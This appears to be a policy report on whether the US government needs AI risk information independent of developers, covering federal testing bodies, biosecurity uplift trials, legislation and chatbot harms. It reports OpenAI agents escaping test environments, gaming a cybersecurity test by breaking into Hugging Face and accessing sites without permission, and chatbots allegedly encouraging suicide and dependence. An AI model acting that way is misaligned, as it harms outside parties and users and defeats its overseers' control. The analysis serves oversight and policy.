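# Whether the US Government Needs Its Own Sources of Information on AI Risks to Public Health and Safety

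## The claim and the federal bodies involved

US law defines artificial intelligence (AI) broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, which includes spam filters. Since 2023, most of the safety debate in Washington has been about a much smaller group, frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models write software, answer questions about medicine and chemistry, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called developers.

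An AI model that finds flaws in software can help people fix them or break into systems, and much the same is true of models' abilities in biology. Federal officials have to judge how serious these risks are, but most of their information comes from the developers. The government also tests models, but developers take part voluntarily and the office that does most of the testing is small. This report therefore examines the claim that the US government needs accurate information about AI risks to public health and safety from sources independent of the companies building the technology.

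Developers and outside testers study a model through evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and is sometimes just a cleverly worded request. Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from it, while testing it with them off shows what someone could get after a successful jailbreak or after stealing the model. Developers publish the results of their own evaluations in a system card, a report released with a new model. System cards are often the best public evidence available, but the developer chooses most of the tests and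 writes the report.

### What the claim does not include

The claim is about what officials know, though people often hear it as a demand for regulation. Someone can accept it and still reject all three proposals that tend to accompany it, which concern what companies may do or must disclose.

Take licensing, under which a developer would need the government's permission before training or selling a model. Wanting facts does not commit anyone to that. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings, yet it licenses no airline and grounds no aircraft. (The word "license" causes some confusion of its own: the proposed FRONTIER Act would license private auditors, which is a different matter from licensing models.)

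A second proposal is that companies should publish more. That would enlarge the public record and let outsiders catch some errors, but the companies would still run the tests and write up the results, so officials would get more information from the same source. Conversely, the government could run its own tests, keep all the results confidential and not require companies to publish anything.

The federal government can also stop a release. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, days after launch, citing national security. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, used the episode to argue for better measurement. It said that Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous and claimed rival models could do the same, that the government had shown almost none of its evidence,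 and that nobody neutral could settle the matter. Officials can therefore have the power to halt a product without having evidence that others can check, and the reverse is also possible.

Accepting the claim but rejecting the other three would roughly mean a system in which developers volunteer their models, federal scientists test them and pass warnings to whoever needs them, and the developer decides what to release and what to publish. As written, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, comes close to that system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of formal licensing.

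Most supporters want more than this minimum, and they combine the proposals in different ways. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, accepts mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before public release and would have developers disclose the findings and how they responded. But the evaluators' role would be to recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". If they missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This provision most clearly separates the scheme from licensing, under which a developer usually has to wait for permission.

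The separation is logical, but it may not hold up politically. Anyone who expects test results to be used to support a licensing regime has a reason to resist the tests. That objection deserves consideration as an objection to what might follow from the claim.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Federal officials face decisions that turn on facts about the harms of AI.
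2. Developers hold many of those facts.
3. What developers choose to disclose is not reliable enough on its own.
4. Other sources can supply accurate information in time to be useful.
5. The benefits of the government having this information exceed the costs, including the dangers of the government holding it.

The argument needs all five, so each will be tested in turn.

The first premise requires actual decisions that some possible finding would change. Even an accurate test is no use to officials if they would do the same thing whatever it showed.

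The second and third premises are easy to confuse. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states the second when it describes critical information about frontier capabilities as "siloed in private companies". A company could hold all the facts and still share them faithfully, so the third premise, that companies' disclosures are unreliable, needs its own support. It can be true even if no company lies. CSET's reasons are that a company may keep quiet about an advanced capability to keep it from competitors, and about an incident to protect its reputation. Disclosures could also err in either direction, since a developer may play down a danger to protect sales or exaggerate one to make its product sound powerful.

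The fourth premise is a matter of science and logistics, because an independent tester can still be wrong, or can reach the right answer six months after the model has gone out of use. The fifth is partly about money and delay, and partly about what happens to sensitive information once the federal government has it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that putting model details and cyber-threat data together in federal systems could make those systems a target for malicious actors.

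### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

In a policy blueprint, OpenAI argues that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development, and that a stronger government evaluator would help them see more. OpenAI's support is some evidence for this view because the company would have to submit to the evaluations, but the evidence is weaker because the blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

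The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published the memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. The memo proposes that Congress fund a clearinghouse in the Commerce Department, initially at about $8 million a year. The clearinghouse would sort between 100 and 1,000 reports of dangerous capabilities annually and send each to an agency able to respond. Developers would have to report, but the plan would not restrict how they conduct their business. The plan would only partly meet the government's need for its own sources of information, because the mandatory reports would still come from developers. The independent information would come from others, including government evaluators and outside security researchers.

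CSET favors what it calls light-touch measures, including public disclosure, whistleblower protections and wider access for outside researchers. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and bipartisan allies backed a 2024 bill to give the government's AI testing center a permanent basis in law.

On the other side, scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally hold that existing law covers most harms from AI and that new federal oversight tends to protect large incumbents. This view mainly challenges the first and fifth premises. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI czar until earlier this year, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stoking fear to capture its regulators. This is an odd objection to the claim, because if developers do exaggerate the dangers, officials have one more reason to check for themselves. Sacks also signed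 the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which gave government testers a role in assessing frontier models. He seems to object more to regulation based on alarm than to measuring the risks.

### CAISI and its three names

The federal body most relevant to the claim is a small Commerce Department unit that has had three names in three years. It is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory.

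The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce planned for the institute to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and address known ones (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025.

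That change altered the work as well as the name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigns CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, looks for back doors in them, and acts as industry's main point of contact in government. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, so the office that tests the industry's products also advocates for the industry abroad. The narrower focus matters for public health because the mission covers engineered pathogens but doesn't mention bad medical advice from a chatbot or a chatbot's effect on a depressed teenager.

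The unit's third name came from President Trump's effort to replace the word "artificial". He told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that the word makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their public communications, websites and reports. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications as directed, according to the law firm Wiley's account in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. An October 12 Reuters report, carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, already uses the unit's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),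 so the name very likely changed in the two weeks after the order.

This time only the vocabulary changed. The mission on the unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory meaning of artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to cover spam filters, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can change the statute. This report refers to the unit under all three of its names as CAISI, the name used in most documents since mid-2025.

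By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that no one outside the developer could yet use. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which also reported that White House officials had drawn the unit's staff closer and that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST did release a CAISI draft for public comment on November 24, about two weeks after that story, titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. The draft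 covers testing methods and does not replace the missing reports on how safely particular systems performed, which members of Congress had begun asking about in August.

### The other federal bodies

Several agencies with larger budgets and older powers do parts of the same job. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads the classified testing that determines which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding security directives to civilian agencies and helps states, local authorities and the operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Congressional Research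 Service noted that the Treasury had made no specific funding request for the clearinghouse for 2027. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, CSET reports.

Federal responsibilities for AI incidents overlap. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks through the limits its operator set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should share details of these incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, while any legally required report of a cybersecurity incident goes to CISA. A developer could therefore end up reporting a single incident to all three agencies, though the reports to CAISI and the NSA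 would be voluntary.

On paper, federal work on AI risk is mostly security work, and the health agencies are surprisingly absent from it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks outbreaks and injuries, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including those that run on AI. These agencies are the best placed to notice people getting hurt. Yet the Congressional Research Service does not name either of them, or their parent Department of Health and Human Services, among the agencies assigned tasks by Executive Order 14409. CAISI's page names Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community as partners, but does not mention Health and Human Services. The health agencies may well cooperate informally.

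The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can order companies to answer questions even when it suspects no violation. It used that power in 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up in October 2026 under National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

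Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write reporting duties into law. It relies for analysis on the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members on request, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs and assesses new technologies. Neither runs a laboratory for testing frontier models. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment until it cut off the office's funding in 1995.

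## Which harms count and what officials have to decide

The first premise is that federal officials face decisions that depend on facts about AI's harms. How well this premise holds depends on the harm. Some harms would come suddenly and hurt many people at once, for example if a model helped someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attackers used AI to shut down hospitals or utilities, or a developer lost control of a model. Others build up gradually, one user at a time, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm, becomes someone's main source of company, or gives bad medical advice.

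The distinction between gradual and sudden harms isn't perfectly sharp, since small intrusions into hospital networks can also add up. But gradual harms produce early cases that officials can learn from before most of the damage happens, while a sudden harm may have no earlier cases.

### Sudden harms

For biological weapons, the pending decision is whether to make every supplier of synthetic DNA screen its sales. A White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers who check both the order and the customer. Privately funded labs, companies and individuals can still buy elsewhere. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the checks to every supplier, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.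 What about everyone else?* urges Congress to merge and pass them. Facts about AI can matter to this decision even though the duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers and not necessarily on AI developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out.

The urgency of those bills depends largely on how much AI helps an untrained person make a pathogen. If lack of knowledge was the main obstacle and chatbots now remove it, controlling access to materials matters more. A June letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) to the White House science office quoted researchers and AI executives who see "a real possibility" of that. Knowing how much AI helps matters to a legislator who is weighing the risk against the cost to suppliers, but not to someone who favors universal screening anyway.

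The best laboratory evidence shows little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal lab experience. One group used only the internet, and the other also used the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance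 and a large benefit.

The effect looks much bigger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, although the study had just 57 participants. The obvious explanation for the gap is that lab work takes hands-on skill, but wrong advice from the models may also have contributed. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a think tank, reviewed the lab participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Better models won't give novices hands-on skill, but they will make fewer mistakes, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22% and recent models working alone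 scored 55% to 61%, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026).

Skeptics answer that building a biological weapon takes many steps, most of them physical. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that an attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of finishing. But if AI raised the odds at every step to 70%, the chance of finishing would rise about tenfold, to roughly 8%. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with only the first step, so much of the dispute is about how many steps it helps with. No AI-enabled biological attack had happened as of February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so nobody can settle the dispute by looking at past attacks.

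Officials currently have to decide how leniently to treat victims of cyberattacks. In November 2026, Trump's AI task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed, as Geller reported in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. The relief would last 12 months and officials could extend it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Arabic in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The decision to extend it should depend on whether AI is defeating reasonable precautions or only finding organizations that took none.

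There is good evidence that attackers use AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that criminals and groups associated with states use it in real operations, though it relies on security analyses by the AI companies. The extra damage this does to hospitals and utilities is much harder to estimate. Trump's AI task force discussed ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*), which suggests that officials do not have a good count of attacks.

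Loss of control has the clearest recent record. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the agent hadn't gone rogue and had basically cheated at its task, but Hugging Face suffered a break-in either way. CNA reported that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

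Officials have to decide whether to make developers report such incidents. The task force is considering this and has until about the start of February 2027 to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The decision depends on how often models break their limits and how promptly developers disclose it voluntarily. The late disclosures are already evidence about promptness. The known cases give only a minimum for how often models break their limits. They involve damage to computer systems or stray paperwork, such as the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during testing, and they reveal little about how bad a worse failure could be.

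### Gradual harms

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer harms in October 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). It may have to decide whether to bring a case over self-harm, which would depend on whether chatbots contribute to deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

Most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits. *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (Hamit, 2026) cites lawyers who say OpenAI faced 18 similar suits in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. Police found no family or emotional cause for that death. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports OpenAI's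 reply in the best-known case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The company said Adam had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT.

These cases justify an investigation, but they don't show how common such deaths are. Bengio and colleagues noted that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In a population that large, some people will die by suicide every week even if chatbots have no effect. To know how many deaths chatbots add, officials would need to compare users with similar people who don't use them, and to count anyone a chatbot persuaded to get help.

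The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker still. The FTC questioned the makers of companion chatbots in 2025 and can choose whether to act against designs that encourage reliance. It would want to know whether the design creates the dependence or whether lonely people seek out chatbots, because a design change would do far more good in the first case. The mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that fosters "unhealthy dependencies", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. Adam Raine told ChatGPT it was his only friend, and it answered at length that it was still there and still his friend. Cases like these show that dependence can become severe, but not how common it is or whether the chatbot's design causes it.

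A narrower legal question is whether the FTC should concern itself with ordinary errors in AI medical advice. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on AI and deception, described in Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). The statement treats deliberate distortion as a possible violation but sees no concern in "hallucinations" by themselves, meaning errors that come from the technology's limits. Whether that approach is right for medical errors depends partly on how often people follow wrong advice and come to harm. The FTC cites data suggesting that consumers accept AI outputs without independent checking more than 90% of the time.

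The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that she died in February 2026 after following ChatGPT's plan to taper off her medication. RadarOnline, a tabloid, also reports in *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits* (2026) that she exchanged 10,761 messages with the chatbot in one month. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. A single alleged death can prompt the FTC to look for others, but sensible policy also needs to account for the patients chatbots help.

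So the first premise holds for all six harms, but officials need different facts for each. Testing a model before release could inform the decision about biological harm, but would do little to show whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier over a year.

### How legal definitions direct attention

Agencies look mainly for what the law tells them to look for, and current proposals and orders point them toward sudden harms. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, centers on "catastrophic risk". To qualify, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

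- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a chatbot contributed to 5,000 deaths in a year, each after a separate conversation. No single incident would come near the threshold of 50. A lawyer might argue that one faulty update, sent to every user on the same day, was a single incident, but bad medical advice would still be hard to fit into any of the three routes. The bill's reporting duties depend partly on the same definition, so a developer could comply fully without telling the government about those deaths.

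The definition also leaves out information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make much the same point about their chatbots' answers on pathogens, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one chatbot, said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. It is unclear whether an answer counts as publicly available if every fact in it was public but the model chose and combined them. Two careful evaluators could therefore get the same output from the same test and disagree about whether it revealed a catastrophic risk.

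Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower because it makes a model's cyber capabilities the only test of whether it is "covered". A model that was highly capable in virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own mission. The task force plans to consider a somewhat wider range of risks. In October it agreed to commission a report on risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and it plans a separate committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

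Neither the bill nor the order assigns anyone to collect evidence of gradual harm as deliberately as the NSA tests for hacking skills. A defender of these texts could fairly say that no single law has to cover everything and that the FTC already protects consumers, but that division of labor makes sense only if someone collects the evidence.

### What a test is worth

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Officials need estimates of these probabilities and sizes to make that comparison. The following example uses only invented numbers to show when a test would or would not improve their decision.

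Suppose officials think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm. Delaying a model prevents that harm but causes 5 units of other harm, whether the model is dangerous or safe. Without a test, releasing the model causes an expected 10 units of harm (10% of 100) and delaying it causes 5, so officials should delay.

Now suppose an independent source can test the model. Officials delay the model if the test flags it and release it otherwise. One version of the test catches 80% of dangerous models and another catches 40%. Both wrongly flag 10% of safe models.

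| What happens | Cost | Chance with the 80% test | Chance with the 40% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model flagged and delayed | 5 | 8% | 4% |
| Dangerous model missed and released | 100 | 2% | 6% |
| Safe model wrongly flagged and delayed | 5 | 9% | 9% |
| Safe model cleared and released | 0 | 81% | 81% |
| **Expected cost** | | **2.85** | **6.65** |

The better test cuts the expected loss from 5 to 2.85, so it is worth up to 2.15 units to officials. Following the weaker test gives an expected loss of 6.65, which is worse than delaying every time, so officials who have only that test should ignore it and delay.

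Delay is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%, because the expected harm from release (more than 5% of 100) is then greater than the harm of 5 from delay. When the better test clears a model, the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 2.4%, which is low enough to release it. When the weaker test clears one, the chance falls only to about 6.9%, so delay is still the better choice. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 57% of dangerous models before it makes sense to release the models it clears. An inaccurate independent source can therefore do harm if officials trust it.

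Even the better test is useful only to officials who initially put the probability of danger between about 0.7% and 19%. Officials who start above that range would delay release even after a clean result, and those who start below it would release the model even after a warning. Expert disagreement about biological risk suggests that many officials could reasonably start within the range.

Real tests also take time. The wet-lab trial required four people's dedicated work for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, although the next such trial should go faster. If officials held back a model for a year to wait for a result, the delay would no longer be a minor burden.

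### Waiting for harm and leaving it to the courts

Someone could accept all of this and still think the government should wait, because developers know their own products better than any regulator and the threat of damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Officials would not have to predict harms. Lawsuits also produce information, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, sounded close to this view when he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk.

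For reversible harms, the objection is largely right. A death is never reversible for the family, but society can correct its mistake, because a company can change its chatbot after the first cases and spare later users. Waiting is a reasonable policy if someone is counting the cases, but courts do this badly. According to Hamit, OpenAI said that Alice Carrier, the Canadian woman whose mother sued in June 2026, had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. A verdict would come after that version had been withdrawn. It would also settle what the company owed one family without estimating how many others had been harmed. Plaintiffs also have to prove causation, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied it in the Raine case. Independent data on injuries would make liability work better, whichever side the data favored.

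Officials need information about irreversible harms before they happen, because there may be no second chance, even though this information will be less certain than a count of injuries. If an engineered disease killed a million people, no developer could pay for the damage, and a company has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. The attacker would probably bear most of the blame and might be dead or unknown.

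Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests classifying uses of AI partly by how reversible their errors are, and agreeing in advance on controls that tighten if particular warning signs appear. This approach avoids imposing early restrictions on mere suspicion, but it works only if someone measures the warning signs.

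Cyberattacks fall in between, because a utility can restore its computers but a patient's death during a hospital outage is permanent. Relying on liability alone is also a problem, since fear of penalties can keep victims from reporting attacks, so the task force wants regulators to hold back for now. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats, but as of mid-November 2026 it was due to expire in December.

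## What developers know and the government does not

The second premise is that developers hold many of the facts officials need. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car may know about an old crash that the buyer is unaware of, but the buyer can close that gap by paying a mechanic to inspect the car.

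Gaps like this are normal between companies and governments, and most are harmless. A gap matters to the argument only if the missing facts could change a federal decision and officials could not find them out at a reasonable cost. The company's reason for secrecy also matters, because a good reason for not publishing something often doesn't justify withholding it from an official who must keep it confidential.

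### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which were searching for the answers to their cybersecurity test. By May 26, about seven weeks earlier, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed that models in testing had reached the internet without permission, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI described both episodes in a technical report on August 26.

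Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion into the company's systems by AI agents. The company had detected the attack earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. Its staff used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and worked out within hours what the intruder had done and what it had reached, but they could not tell whose model it was.

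OpenAI disclosed that fact five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact. OpenAI did not say which company approached the other. Axios reported that on July 19, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI's agents broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

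The date federal officials found out is harder to establish. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16 but did not name the agencies. A person familiar with the matter said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, according to *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but neither person gave a date.

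On July 23, an official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed on the break-in (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). That is the first firm date for the White House's knowledge of it, two days after OpenAI's public statement, though officials may well have known sooner. The FBI declined to comment (Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026)). None of these accounts describes a federal agency noticing the break-in on its own.

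Once officials did know, they had little to check OpenAI's account against. On July 21 the company described the stronger of the models involved as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Bloomberg's source said three models were involved in the attack, while OpenAI's technical report put the number at two. Accounts often change during an investigation, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the number, but the records that would confirm it belong to OpenAI.

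### What the companies hold

Outsiders can reproduce some unpublished evaluation results fairly cheaply. If a system card leaves out a test, anyone with an account can usually run a similar one on the released model for the price of computing and staff time. Tests on people, such as the laboratory trial with novices, cost far more. Outsiders normally can't test a version of the model with its safeguards off, or find out which tests a company ran and chose not to report.

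Bengio and colleagues noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company has a good reason not to publish exactly which dangerous questions its model answers well, since attackers could use the list. Publishing overall scores carries much less of that risk, and the concern does not apply to sharing results with cleared officials.

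Training data, the material from which a model learns, is much harder to reconstruct. Officials would benefit from knowing whether a developer removed research on dangerous pathogens before training, because that might limit what the model can teach. Outsiders can probe a finished model for passages it has memorized, but this recovers only fragments and can't show what the developer left out. Rebuilding the whole collection is unrealistic at any price, because it can include licensed, private and machine-written material. Developers keep it secret partly to protect a costly asset from competitors, which is reasonable, and partly because a full list would help people sue them over copyright. They could still tell officials in confidence whether they removed pathogen research.

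Records of what users ask and what chatbots reply would be the most useful evidence on gradual harms. Researchers can survey users or ask volunteers to donate their conversations, which is affordable but misses people who are ashamed, very ill or dead. Privacy is a strong reason to keep the records secret, even from the government, because people tell chatbots things they would not want any official to read. But partial access is possible. A federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other news organizations, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*.

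Developers also lack some of the information needed to count cases of gradual harm. A company can read a conversation about suicide without learning whether the user survived. Government death records show who died but not what a chatbot told them, so counting these cases would require both sources.

Near misses are failures that stopped short of serious damage, like the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June. An outsider can reconstruct one only if it leaves traces on computers outside the developer's control. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). If OpenAI had not disclosed the pause, an outsider would have had almost no way to learn why it happened.

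Companies sometimes have good reasons to hold back details of such failures. An early announcement could expose a security hole before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organizations when that protects them, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. These reasons justify delaying disclosure or removing some details, but they don't justify keeping the whole event from the government. Fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit can also keep a company silent, but it isn't a good reason to withhold information.

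Even developers may not know what their own records contain. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, reported that AI systems had carried out unwanted actions largely without their makers' knowledge at the time. OpenAI expected its review of old activity logs to take months. A duty to report what the company knows would not cover incidents recorded only in logs that nobody has read.

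### Models in internal use

The capabilities of a company's unreleased models are the hardest thing to learn from outside. Outsiders cannot test these models and can only extrapolate from public ones. Extrapolation is reliable only while progress is steady, so it fails when a new model is suddenly much better, which is when officials would most want to know.

Companies use these models internally. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff used an unreleased model, "Model 2", heavily for coding, for longer tasks that the model carries out on its own, and for generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal. A model can therefore affect the public without being released, and a system that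 tests models only just before release would miss it.

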